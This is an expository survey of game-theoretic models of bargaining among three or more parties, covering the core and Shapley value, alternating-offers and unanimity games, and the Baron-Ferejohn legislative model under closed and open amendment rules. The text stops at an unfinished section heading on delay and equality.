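# Bargaining among three or more parties: legislative, multilateral and coalition models

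## What a third bargainer changes

Multilateral bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties over something that they can divide or decide together. Legislators bargain over how to spread a budget across their districts, parties over the terms of a coalition government, and firms over the terms of a cartel. Economists and political scientists study such negotiations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In noncooperative game theory, they model the individual moves (offers, votes, refusals) and look for strategies that each party would stick to in its own interest. In cooperative game theory, they start from what each group of parties could get by acting together and work out the payoffs without modeling the moves. The best-known noncooperative model of bargaining has a single clear solution for two parties but often not for three,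 and a small example shows why.

### Three parties and 100 units

Parties A, B and C have 100 units to divide. Any division that two of them vote for takes effect, and each cares only about its own share.

Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can propose 60 for A and 40 for C, which both prefer. B now has nothing, so B offers C an even split, which raises C's share from 40 to 50. That leaves A with nothing, and A can win B back by offering B 60 and keeping 40. These counteroffers can continue indefinitely. An equal three-way split is no more stable, because A and B hold 66⅔ between them and could vote themselves 50 each.

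Kalai (2007) gives the general argument in *Games in Coalitional Form*. In any division of the whole among three players, some pair gets less than the whole, so those two can take everything and both gain. The core, which is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone, is therefore empty in this game.

A second way to see this generalises better. For a division to be safe, each pair of parties would need at least 100 between them. Adding the requirements for the three pairs counts every party twice, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but there are only 100 units. Bondareva and Shapley, working separately in the 1960s, turned this kind of counting into an exact test. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) explains the test as time-sharing, in which each party spends half its time in each of its two pairs. Here the part-time pairs would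 produce 150 in total, while all three parties together produce 100. If payoffs can be transferred like money, the core contains at least one division exactly when no such part-time arrangement produces more than the full group.

The example is more general than it looks. Kalai describes a parliament where a bill needs 50 votes and the three parties have 12, 38 and 49 seats. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do so alone, so this is the same game, and the party with 49 seats is no stronger than the others. In Serrano's larger parliament, one party has 35 seats, five have 13 each, and a bill needs 51 votes. If the large party gets everything, the five small ones can instead agree to take a fifth each. The large party can then break up their deal by offering a third each to two of them and keeping a third for itself, and so on.

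The core can be very different under other voting rules. If all three parties must consent to a division of the 100 units, no pair can act without the third, so every division of the full 100 is in the core. If one party has 90 of the 100 seats, as in another of Serrano's examples, the core contains only the division that gives that party everything.

Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability. That seems right, but an empty core doesn't imply that the parties will quarrel forever. In the chain above, A left a deal worth 50 for one worth 60 and one step later had nothing. If A had foreseen this, it might have kept the first deal. The core ignores such foresight because it tests each division only against the next objection. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, treat farsighted parties and cycles of objections as problems that a theory of coalitions must address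 explicitly.

### The two-party benchmark

The standard model of bargaining between two parties who need each other's consent is alternating offers, which Ståhl and Rubinstein developed in the 1970s and 1980s. One party proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the roles switch and a new round begins. An agreement that comes one round later keeps only a fraction δ of its value. This fraction, called the discount factor, is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for patient parties. If both are equally patient, the first proposer gets 1/(1+δ) of the total and the other party gets δ/(1+δ). This is because a responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets the proposer's share, x, in the next round, which is worth δx now. The first proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps x = 1 − δx. With δ = 0.9 and 100 units, the proposer gets about 52.6 and the responder about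 47.4, and the gap closes as δ approaches 1.

This outcome is a benchmark because it is the only one possible when threats must be credible. Without that condition, any division is possible, because a responder could announce that it will refuse anything below 80. But if δ is 0.9, a responder who expects 80 next round should take 75 now, since waiting is worth only 72. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs. It is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Ray (2006) proves uniqueness in *Binding Agreements I*. Let M and m be the largest and smallest shares that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The responder expects at most M next round, so the proposer can secure at least 1 − δM. The responder also expects at least m, so the proposer gets at most 1 − δm. Hence M − m is no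 larger than δ(M − m), and since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

If the players differ in patience, the first proposer's share becomes (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets about 71 units out of 100. If the two factors are swapped, the proposer gets about 36. The result requires finely divisible money. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that if a dollar can be split only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is again an equilibrium outcome, though they think this case rarely matters in practice.

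### Exclusion, competition, blocking and punishment

When two parties bargain, neither can get anything without the other. When three bargain under majority rule, A and B can settle and leave C with nothing, however patient or reasonable C is. The threat of exclusion also makes B and C compete for a deal with A. If B asks A for 50 in return for its vote, C may offer its own for 45, and B may then come down to 40. How far they undercut each other depends on what B and C could expect if they both refused and talks continued.

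Unanimity removes the competition, but it lets C block a deal even when A and B agree completely. Either side can also block a deal in a two-party negotiation, but that refusal doesn't stop two other parties who already agree.

The least obvious addition is a new kind of punishment, in which the parties punish a greedy proposer by rewarding someone who rejects the proposal. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties take turns proposing how to divide 100, and all must agree. Suppose everyone expects A to propose 40 for itself and 30 for each of the others, but A demands 80. The other two are left to share 20, so one of them, B, can get at most 20 by accepting. Suppose also that everyone responds to A's demand by expecting B to receive the whole 100 in the next round. If the discount factor δ is at least one half, refusing is worth at least 50 to B, so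 B refuses and A ends up with nothing.

This threat is not credible with two parties, because the party due to end up with nothing could, on its turn, offer the other slightly more than waiting is worth and keep the rest. With three, another party can profit from refusing that offer too, so the threat stays credible and can support any division as a subgame-perfect outcome, whereas the two-party model has only one such outcome.

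### The parts of a noncooperative model

To get a prediction from the 100-unit game, the theorist has to fill in what the example left open. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) did this for legislatures, partly because social choice theory, the general study of voting, did not explain where the agenda came from. The model has to specify who proposes, who votes, how many yes votes suffice, how much delay reduces the payoffs, and what happens if nobody ever agrees.

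In each round, a random draw chooses one of the three parties as proposer, with a recognition probability of one third each. The quota is two votes out of three, including the proposer's. The parties vote on each proposal immediately, without amendments, and if it fails there is a new draw. If they never agree, everyone gets zero. δ can represent impatience, but Binmore and colleagues show that much the same analysis works if the parties do not mind waiting but fear that talks may break down after a refusal. In a legislature, δ might be a member's chance of re-election.

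In a version with only two rounds and δ = 0.9, the proposer in the last round can keep all 100, since the others get nothing by voting no (by the usual convention, an indifferent party votes yes). Before the last draw, each party therefore has a one-in-three chance of 100 and expects 33⅓. This is its continuation value in the first round, which is what it expects to receive if the present proposal fails and bargaining goes on. Because it would come a round later, it is worth 30 now. A party votes for any first-round proposal that gives it at least 30, and the proposer needs just one such vote, so the division is 70, 30 and 0, an instance of the pattern that Baron and Ferejohn found for larger legislatures. B and C will not undercut each other below 30, because each can expect that much by refusing.

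Knowing in advance who will propose last can change the division a great deal. If all three parties know from the start that B will propose in the last round, and everything else stays the same, B expects 100 from a refusal and C expects nothing. A, proposing first, can then win C's vote without giving C anything, and keeps the whole 100 instead of 70. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) examines three-party games in which a majority divides a dollar over a limited number of rounds, varying how much the parties know about who will propose next. Most work that extends Baron and Ferejohn keeps the next proposer unknown and draws each one independently, usually with equal chances, so its predictions depend on that assumption.

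If the number of rounds is unlimited, there is no last round to reason back from, and parties can condition their actions on everything that has happened, including who was greedy, who refused and who still deserves a reward. Researchers therefore usually consider only stationary equilibria, which are subgame-perfect equilibria in which parties act the same way in structurally identical situations, whatever happened before. In the 100-unit game, every new draw creates the same situation as the first. Even if A has left B out three times in a row, in a stationary equilibrium B judges A's fourth proposal only by the share it offers. The continuation value is then the same after every failed vote, and for three identical parties who agree at once it is again 33⅓.

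Whether stationarity is a reasonable assumption is disputed. One defence, in the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), is that punishing past conduct requires a complete memory of the proceedings, which newly elected members may not have. Binmore and colleagues find stationarity hard to justify, at least in the two-party game. It restricts beliefs as well as behaviour, so even if a party has demanded 60 in every round so far, its opponent must still expect it to demand 50 in the next. Their objection doesn't affect the result with two parties, where the outcome is unique even without stationarity. It is more serious with three, because stationarity is often the assumption that selects the outcome.

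### The same game without the moves

A cooperative analysis of the example has no proposer and no δ. It needs only a characteristic function v(S), which gives the amount each coalition S can secure by itself. One party alone gets v = 0, any two get v = 100, and all three get v = 100. The core is the set of ways to divide 100 that give every coalition at least its v. It is empty here because, as the earlier addition showed, satisfying every pair would take at least 150.

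The Shapley value, which always exists, assigns each party its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the parties could join. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, calculates it for this game. The six possible orders are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The first party to join adds nothing, since one party alone secures nothing. The second raises the total from 0 to 100, and the third adds nothing more. A joins second in two of the six orders, BAC and CAB, so its value is 200/6, or 33⅓. B and C have the same value.

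Shapley derived the value from four principles that a fair division might satisfy: the parties share out everything, those who contribute the same get the same, those who contribute nothing get nothing, and the value of two games added together is the sum of their separate values. He proved that only one rule satisfies all four. In the 100-unit game, the first two are enough to force equal thirds. Serrano therefore treats the Shapley value as mainly a recommendation and the core as mainly a prediction, but warns that this distinction is a simplification. Equal thirds is not a prediction of where the parties will end up, because any two of them can do better by leaving.

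Each party also expects 33⅓ in the two-round game before the first draw, when nobody knows who will propose. The vote then gives 70, 30 and 0, so the average shares are equal even though every outcome is unequal. The characteristic function cannot represent this difference because it contains neither the draw nor the vote. It also doesn't show which two parties will form the majority. Serrano's standard setting assumes that all parties end up in one coalition and that outsiders cannot reduce what a coalition secures.

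The noncooperative model fills these gaps, but its results depend on the procedure it assumes. It reaches an agreement where the core is empty largely because its rules stop the chain of counteroffers. Only one proposal is on the floor at a time, and a majority vote ends the game, so C cannot come back the next day with 60 for A. Ray and Vohra likewise set aside enforcement in their survey and assume that an agreement, once made, holds. Real negotiations rarely follow so exact a procedure, and as the known-proposer example shows, a wrong guess about the procedure can make the predicted shares badly wrong. For this reason, Binmore and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A cooperative solution is easier to apply, and a noncooperative model can help decide which cooperative solution fits a given setting.

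Rasmusen (2020) observes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that no noncooperative model has become standard for bargaining among n parties. Researchers are closer to agreement on a model for legislatures. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining*, a review by Eraslan and Evdokimov (2019), starts with Baron and Ferejohn's model and then covers extensions that change the voting weights, the parties' patience, what they divide or how they make proposals.

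## Alternating offers when everyone must agree

The simplest way to add a third party to the alternating-offers model is to keep its rules and require everyone's consent. A proposes a division of the 100 units in the first round, B in the second, C in the third, and then A again. The two responders vote at the same time, and a division takes effect only if both vote yes. Each refusal discounts the payoffs by one more round, and if the parties never agree, all three get nothing.

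### How any division can be an equilibrium

Avner Shaked usually gets credit for showing that these rules can support any division, but never published the result. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, credits Herrero in 1985 with the first proof, for δ above one half, and Haller in 1986 with extending it to every δ.

Haller's strategies depend on which of four states the bargaining is in. In the initial state, the parties expect a particular division, say 20 for A and 40 each for B and C. In each of the other three, they expect one party to get all 100. The proposer offers the division expected in the current state, and the responders accept that division and refuse any other. The state changes only when a proposer departs from the expected division. It then switches, before the vote, to the state in which the next proposer gets everything.

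If A follows the plan, it gets 20. If it proposes anything else, B and C refuse, B claims all 100 in the next round, the others accept, and A gets nothing. (The only other proposal they would accept gives everything to B, which also leaves A with nothing.) So A can't gain by departing from the plan, even if its planned share is zero. A responder can't gain by refusing the planned division either, because the same division is proposed again one round later, when B's 40 is worth only 40δ.

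The responders' behaviour after a departure is harder to justify. Suppose δ is 0.4 and A proposes 30 for itself, 60 for B and 10 for C. If the proposal fails, B gets 100 in the next round, which is worth 40 now, and the others get nothing. All three would be better off if the proposal passed, yet B and C both vote no. Neither can gain by switching to yes alone, because the other's no vote would still block the proposal.

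This depends on simultaneous votes. If C voted after B and saw a yes, C would accept the 10, and B, foreseeing this, would vote yes and get 60. Shaked's strategies still work when votes are taken in turn, but only if δ is at least one half. *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* (Okbay 2012) presents them as giving the next round's 100 to a responder whom the greedy proposer has offered less than 50, so that responder does better by refusing even if its vote is decisive.

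The condition on δ weakens as the number of parties grows. At least one of the n − 1 responders must be offered less than 1/(n − 1) of the total, so the same argument works for any δ of at least 1/(n − 1), which is 0.1 with eleven parties.

### Late agreement and no agreement

The outcome of this game need not be fair or efficient. Carvalho points out that Haller's strategies can support a division that wastes part of the total, such as 10 for each party with 70 thrown away. They can also support agreement at any later date. For example, the parties may expect a particular division in round 10, with the responders refusing every offer until then. If a proposer tries to reach agreement earlier, play switches to the state in which the next proposer gets everything. With δ = 0.9, an equal split in round 10 is worth about 13 units to each party at the start, compared with 33 if they agreed at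 once.

In another of Carvalho's equilibria, the parties never reach agreement. Every proposer demands all 100, and every responder rejects any proposal that gives it less than 100. No proposal can satisfy both responders, so each knows that the other will block any proposal it might accept.

These last strategies ignore the past, so requiring stationarity doesn't exclude them. Voting in turn rules them out because, when refusal leads to nothing, the last responder would accept any positive offer that the others had already approved. But if δ is at least one half, parties voting in turn can still disagree forever by promising everything to someone who refuses a reasonable proposal.

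### What stationary strategies predict

Herrero also proved that when the responders vote in turn and strategies are stationary, only one equilibrium remains. Let x be the proposer's share. B proposes next and would then get x, so A must offer B δx now. C would get δx from B's proposal in the next round, which is worth δ²x now. A keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx − δ²x, or x = 1/(1 + δ + δ²). With δ = 0.9, A gets 36.9%, B 33.2% and C 29.9%.

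With n parties, the shares are proportional to 1, δ, δ², ..., δⁿ⁻¹, in the order in which the parties will propose. With ten parties and δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 15.4% of the total and the last gets 5.9%.

These figures depend on the rotation of proposers. If the first party to refuse became the next proposer, each responder could expect x one round later by refusing, so the proposer would have to offer each of them δx. The proposer would then get 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ) and each other party δ/(1 + (n − 1)δ). With ten parties and δ = 0.9, these shares are 11.0 and 9.9 percent. Under either rule, the shares become equal as δ approaches 1.

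The order of turns can affect the outcome even when the delay between offers is very short, if the parties bargain over something other than a single sum of money. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2009) gives an example in which parties 1 and 2 divide a cake while party 3 has a separate payoff that takes nothing from the others. As the time between offers shrinks, party 1's share approaches one third and party 2's approaches two thirds, because party 2 proposes immediately after party 1, but party 1 has to wait through party 3's turn before it can answer party 2. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, would give parties 1 and 2 half each. The paper proves that stationary outcomes approach that solution if the boundary of the feasible payoffs is smooth, so that parties can always trade small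 gains with one another.

### Letting parties settle separately

The threats in Shaked's and Haller's models work because one player's refusal cancels everything the others have accepted. Several other models remove this power to cancel and so get a single equilibrium without assuming stationarity.

In models by Jun and by Chae and Yang, the proposer makes an offer to only one other party. Chae and Kim (2018) explain in *The effects of third-party transfers in sequential anchored bargaining* that if that party accepts, its share is settled and the remaining n − 1 parties bargain over the rest. If it refuses, all n parties continue bargaining in a different order. No third party votes on the offer, so nobody can be rewarded for blocking a deal between two others.

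In Krishna and Serrano's *Multilateral Bargaining* (1996), the proposer still makes offers to everyone, but each party that accepts can leave with its share. Those who refuse keep bargaining with the proposer over what is left. Suppose A keeps a and offers b to B, and C accepts its own share and leaves. If B refuses, A and B have a + b to divide, and B proposes next. The two-party formula gives B a present value of δ/(1 + δ) of that sum. Setting b equal to this amount gives b = δa. The same holds for C, so A gets 1/(1 + 2δ), or 35.7 units when δ is 0.9, and the others get 32.1 each. With n parties, the proposer gets 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ), the same share as in the stationary equilibrium where the party that refuses proposes next.

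A unique equilibrium can still divide the total unevenly. In Chae and Kim's model, one party must reach agreement with each of the others in a fixed order, finishing each deal before starting the next. When all the parties are very patient, the first of the others takes half of the total, the second takes half of what remains, and so on. A developer who needed five such agreements would keep about 3% of the total.

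Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, also use a fixed series of two-party sessions, but one party leaves each session with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next. The unique outcome approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1, which for equally placed parties dividing money means equal shares. But when the two parties in a session also negotiate over who leaves, as in Suh and Wen (2003), *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol*, patient parties again have several equilibria, some inefficient. Separate deals can also cause delay. In *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, where one party can move back and forth among the others, the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of parties.

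Secrecy can also undo the result. *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001) lets parties leave with partial agreements but tells each responder only its own share, and several outcomes are possible again. One application is joint and several liability, where a creditor can recover the whole debt from any one of several debtors and may settle with them separately. An earlier model with private shares, *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information* (Baliga and Serrano, 1995), has a single agreement when delay greatly reduces the value of agreeing and many when it reduces that value only slightly. In its strategies, each responder refuses any offer that reduces its own share, and nobody is rewarded for blocking a greedy proposer.

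### Changing what refusal leads to

In the standard game, a refusal hurts every player. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (Driesen, 2021), it hurts only the proposer, who drops out with probability 1 − δ and gets nothing, while the others continue bargaining. Driesen's motivating example is the Belgian coalition talks of 2019–2020, when the party with the most votes had the first chance to form a government but ended up outside it.

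If the parties in this model never agree, they drop out one at a time until the last one takes all 100, so disagreement wastes nothing. Each party can secure its expected winnings from this contest by refusing every offer. These guaranteed amounts add up to 100, so no party can expect more than its own guaranteed amount. With three parties and δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 31.6, the next 33.2 and the last 35.2, so proposing first is now a disadvantage. Many equilibria remain, including some with delay and some with no agreement, but all give the same expected payoffs. This result assumes that the parties value a gamble at its average payoff. If they dislike risk, the contest is worth less to them than the shares they could agree on, and Driesen conjectures that three parties may then have equilibria with different payoffs.

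A firm deadline makes it impossible to promise large rewards for refusal, because the parties can reason back from the last round, in which a refusal leads to nothing. Ambrus and Lu (2010), in *A continuous-time model of multilateral bargaining*, prove that unanimity bargaining with a deadline has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium when chances to propose arrive at random. If the deadline is far away and the parties lose little by waiting, each party's expected share is close to its share of the chances to propose, so a party with half the chances can expect about half the total. The result supports stationarity, since these payoffs approach those of a stationary equilibrium as the deadline recedes. Without a deadline, however, patient parties can again sustain any division in equilibrium.

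### Is stationarity a claim about behaviour?

Ambrus and Lu remark that many papers assume stationarity but few try to justify it. The most direct attempt, Chatterjee and Sabourian's *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (2000), assumes that people prefer simple strategies. It treats one strategy as more complex than another if the two are identical except that the first uses information from earlier rounds where the second uses only information from the current round. Parties choose the simpler strategy only when both give them the same payoff.

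Even this small cost makes equilibrium behaviour stationary, but any division remains possible. This is because Chatterjee and Sabourian use Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require threats to be credible, so a party can still use a threat as simple as "always refuse less than 80". Delay is limited, however. According to the working version, *N-Person Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (2000), agreement must come within the first n rounds, because by then everyone has proposed once and parties who repeat themselves will not do better by waiting. To narrow the outcomes to the single stationary division, Chatterjee and Sabourian also have to add noise to the game, so that parties sometimes have to act on threats that would otherwise go untested.

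Limited memory is a weaker argument for the stationary equilibrium than it first appears. Okbay argues that this equilibrium is again the only one if parties can remember only the previous round. But Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, construct strategies that rely only on the previous round and support any division, and also perpetual delay, if the parties are patient enough. These strategies can punish a greedy proposer without a full record of the talks.

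Stationarity still has some justification. Shaked's and Haller's punishments require all three parties to expect the same person to receive everything in the next round, and the other two to accept a share of zero. The theory doesn't explain how they would form that shared expectation. Strangers who meet once may well not share it, in which case the stationary division is a reasonable first guess, particularly if there is a deadline. It is much less convincing for parties who know one another and can talk about whom to reward. Most models assume stationarity for the practical reason that without it they would predict almost nothing.

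## Proposals under majority rule, with and without amendments

When everyone must agree, a proposer has to satisfy every other party, but under majority rule it can choose whose support to secure and offer the rest nothing. Baron and Ferejohn calculated how much the proposer gains from this choice under a closed rule, where members vote on each proposal immediately, and an open rule, where another member may amend it first. Most later work uses the closed rule, which gives a short formula for the gain. The open rule is harder to analyse, and *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) recently changed its predictions for all but small legislatures.

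### The price of a vote under the closed rule

Suppose a legislature has n members, each equally likely to be the next proposer, and a proposal needs q yes votes, including the proposer's. In the two-round example with three members and δ = 0.9, the division was 70, 30 and 0. The stationary equilibrium of the game with no last round gives the same division, and the reasoning works for any n and q.

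Let the total be 1, and suppose that the members agree in the first round and share out everything. Their expected payoffs before the draw must then add up to 1, and since the members are identical, each expects 1/n. A failed vote leads to a new draw, so 1/n is also the continuation value, which is worth δ/n now. A member therefore votes for any proposal that gives it at least δ/n. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own, buys them at this price from members it picks at random, and keeps

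1 − δ(q − 1)/n.

The payoff a member can expect from these strategies is consistent with this. A member proposes with probability 1/n, and another member proposes and picks it as a partner with probability (q − 1)/n. Its expected payoff is (1/n)(1 − δ(q − 1)/n) + ((q − 1)/n)(δ/n). The terms with δ cancel, which leaves 1/n, as assumed.

For very patient members (δ close to 1) and a total of 100 units, the formula gives these divisions:

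| Members | Votes needed | Proposer | Each partner | Ratio | Members with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 51 | 26 | 51.0 | 1.96 | 26 | 25 |
| 101 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.99 | 51 | 50 |
| any n | n (unanimity) | 100/n | 100/n | 1 | 0 |

Under simple majority rule, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 partners and gives each at most 1/n of the total, so it always keeps more than half. Doubling the size of the legislature roughly doubles the number of partners needed but halves the share each receives, because a member who votes no gives up that share for a chance of proposing next, and that chance is smaller in a larger legislature.

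The proposer's share exceeds a partner's by 1 − δq/n, or (1 − δ) + δ(n − q)/n. The first term is the value that another round of delay would destroy. The second is what the n − q members who get nothing could have expected if the proposal had failed. With 51 members and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 54.1 units more than a partner, of which 10 come from avoiding delay and 44.1 from the 25 members left with nothing. Under unanimity every member gets a share, so only the first term remains, and it approaches zero as the members become more patient. Patience also reduces the advantage under majority rule, but with 51 members the advantage never falls below 49 units.

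Whether this advantage grows with the size of the legislature depends on the measure. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* conclude that larger legislatures reduce proposal power, meaning the proposer's share, which falls from 66.7 units towards 50. Squintani's *Models of Elections* concludes that the proposer's advantage increases with the number of legislators. That is also true if we compare the proposer's share with a partner's, since the difference rises from 33 units towards 50 and the ratio grows without limit.

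Every member still expects 1/n of the total before the draw, but the risk is much greater in a large legislature. With 101 patient members, each has a 1% chance of getting about half the total, a 49.5% chance of getting about 1% of it, and a 49.5% chance of getting nothing.

### When stationary payoffs are unique

The equilibrium doesn't determine who the partners are. The three members could pick partners at random, or A could always pick B, B always pick C, and C always pick A. Either way, each would expect one third. But A and C could not both keep picking B every time. B would then expect more than a third and demand a larger share for its vote than A or C would, so A and C would prefer to deal with each other.

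This pressure makes the expected payoffs unique even though the strategies are not. Eraslan proved this in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model* for every quota short of unanimity, even when members differ in patience or in their chances of proposing.

The result depends on the total being the same whichever coalition forms. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, lets the total vary with the coalition and finds that stationary payoffs may no longer be unique. In one example, a member's participation reduces the total a coalition can divide, so she may prefer to pass when it is her turn to propose. The more often she passes, the more the others can expect, so she would have to offer them more to join her, which gives her even more reason to pass. In another example, with three players,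 several payoffs are possible even though adding a member always increases the total and agreement is always immediate.

Evdokimov recovers uniqueness under two conditions. Every equilibrium must involve immediate agreement, and the members must be gross substitutes, which roughly means that when one becomes more expensive, a proposer is no less likely to include any of the others. The legislature dividing a fixed total satisfies both conditions. The simple formula is therefore fairly reliable for dividing a budget, but less so for, say, a joint venture, where the choice of partners affects how much there is to divide.

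### Rewarding members who reject a proposal

All of this assumes stationary strategies. Baron and Ferejohn also proved that patient members of a legislature with n ≥ 5 seats can support any division if their strategies may depend on history. The exact condition on patience, which *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* restates, is that δ lies between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1. The lower limit is 0.875 for five members and 0.53 for 51, and it approaches one half as the legislature grows.

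In the supporting strategies, members expect every proposer to offer a particular division, and they vote for it. If a proposer offers anything else, a majority rejects it. The next proposer, whoever that is, must offer a division that rewards this majority and gives the deviating proposer nothing. A proposer who fails to do so is punished in the same way.

Suppose five members with δ = 0.9 expect E to receive all 100 units. A instead proposes 40 for itself and 30 each for B and C, which would pass if all three voted for it. B can join D and E in voting no, because they expect the next division to give 40 to B and 30 each to D and E. B's 40 is worth 36 now, more than the 30 A offered. A ends up with nothing, the same as if it had proposed the expected division.

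This works because blocking A takes only three of the other four members. Whatever A proposes, the three who would get the least together receive at most three quarters of the total. The next round's total is worth δ now, so if δ is high enough, it can be split to give each of the three more for voting no. With n members, the same argument requires δ to be at least (n + 1)/(2(n − 1)), which is slightly weaker than the published condition.

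In a legislature of three, both other members must vote against A's proposal to block it. If A offers them slightly more than δ in total, at least one must be getting more than it could expect from waiting. That member accepts, provided it votes as if its vote were decisive. A can therefore always secure close to 1 − δ, so no punishment can hold its share to zero.

*Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* (2018), by Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, finds all subgame-perfect payoffs for three members at every discount factor δ. Any division that gives something to everyone can be proposed and accepted at some δ. The paper also constructs equilibria in which agreement is certain to come arbitrarily late. The general result therefore nearly holds for three members, although no single δ below 1 supports every division.

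Majority rule limits these threats more than unanimity does. Under unanimity, a single well-rewarded member can block a proposal, and the required δ falls towards zero as parties are added. Under majority rule, the reward has to cover a majority of the members, so the required δ never falls below one half. The punishments are also demanding to carry out. If the draw in the example picks C next, C has to propose 40, 30 and 30 for B, D and E and nothing for itself, just to avoid being punished in turn. The class notes describe such threats as only weakly credible when a member is indifferent about enforcing them.

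### How the open rule works

Under the closed rule, a member who dislikes a proposal can only vote against it. The open rule lets one member replace it with a different proposal before the final vote. In Baron and Ferejohn's version, a round has three steps:

1. If there is no proposal on the floor, a random draw picks a proposer, who offers a division.
2. A second draw picks one of the other n − 1 members. That member either endorses the division, which sends it to a final vote, or offers a different division as an amendment.
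3. After an endorsement, everyone votes, and a majority ends the game. If the vote fails, the next round starts again with no proposal. After an amendment, the members choose between the two divisions, and the winner is on the floor when the next round begins at step 2.

Each amendment or failed final vote therefore adds a round. The proposer does not know who will be drawn in step 2. If it offers k of the others enough to endorse the division, it has a k/(n − 1) chance of an immediate final vote. Otherwise someone amends the proposal, and the proposer becomes an ordinary member under somebody else's division. Winning over more members reduces this risk but leaves the proposer a smaller share when the division passes.

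An endorser must also receive a larger share than a partner under the closed rule. A partner who votes no has only a 1/n chance of proposing in the next draw. A member drawn in step 2 is certain to be the next proposer if it refuses to endorse, so its share has to match the value of being the proposer one round later.

In Baron and Ferejohn's closed-rule equilibrium with five members, δ = 0.8 and 100 units to divide, the proposer keeps 68 and gives two partners 16 each. Under an open rule, the proposer keeps 52 and gives two endorsers 24 each. Two of the other four members would endorse this division and two would amend it, so it has an even chance of passing in the first round. The open rule divides the units more equally but can delay agreement.

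An amender also has to decide whom to include in its own division. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, shows that the amender need not start with the members who would get nothing from the proposal on the floor, though they might seem the easiest to please. Amenders can choose their partners at random in several ways, each of which supports its own equilibrium with slightly different payoffs. For example, under Britz and Gersbach's assumption about how amenders shuffle the shares, their formulas give the proposer 50.9 and each endorser 24.6 in the five-member case, instead of 52 and 24.

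### Members who would amend but still vote yes

Baron and Ferejohn predicted that the number of endorsers would fall as members became more patient, until the proposer and endorsers formed a bare majority. In a legislature of 51, that minimum is 25 endorsers, and each proposal then has an even chance of reaching a final vote. In *Legislative Process with Open Rules*, Gersbach and Fahrenberger found that this kind of equilibrium, with three groups of members, does not always exist. In larger legislatures, they found equilibria with four groups and large losses from delay.

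Britz and Gersbach trace the problem to an unstated assumption that any member willing to vote for a proposal is also willing to endorse it. A member who declines to endorse a proposal gets to make the next one, while a member who votes against an endorsed proposal gets only a new draw. The new draw is worth less, so a member will accept less in return for a vote than for an endorsement. A member may therefore want to amend a proposal if given the chance, but vote for the same proposal if someone else has endorsed it.

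With 51 very patient members and 100 units, the equilibrium proposal has four groups:

- The proposer keeps 26.9.
- Seven endorsers get 5.4 each.
- Eighteen members who would vote yes but not endorse get 1.96 each.
- The other 25 members get nothing.

Proposing is worth 5.4 to a member, so the seven are just willing to endorse. A new draw is worth only 1.96, which is enough to secure the other eighteen votes.

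Having 25 endorsers is not an equilibrium here, because the proposer would gain by having fewer. Under Britz and Gersbach's formulas, the proposer would get 5.6 units and each endorser 3.8. If the proposer cut one endorser's share to 1.96, that member would still vote yes. The proposer would save about 1.8 units whenever the division passed, which would still happen 48% of the time. But it would also give up a 2% chance of gaining 3.7 units, the difference between its own share and what it could expect after an amendment. The gain clearly exceeds the loss, and further cuts remain worthwhile until only seven endorsers are left.

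A proposer with seven endorsers would not gain by adding or dropping one. An eighth would add a 2% chance of gaining about 25 units, an expected gain of 0.50, but would also mean giving up another 3.4 units with probability 16%, an expected loss of 0.55. Dropping to six would save 3.4 units with probability 12%, an expected saving of 0.41, but would lose the same 0.50.

Britz and Gersbach prove that with nine or more sufficiently patient members, the equilibrium number of endorsers is the whole number k for which n, the number of members, lies between k² − k and k² + k. This makes k close to the square root of n. With 51 members, for example, k is seven.

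A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Let X be the proposer's share. In a large legislature, a division passes with probability of about k/n, so the right to propose is worth about kX/n more than a new draw, and each endorser must receive this extra amount. The proposer pays it only if the division passes, so the expected cost of one more endorser is about (k/n)(kX/n) = k²X/n². One more endorser also raises the proposer's chance of getting X by about 1/n, which is worth about X/n. The cost equals the gain when k = √n.

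### Delay and equality in larger legislatures

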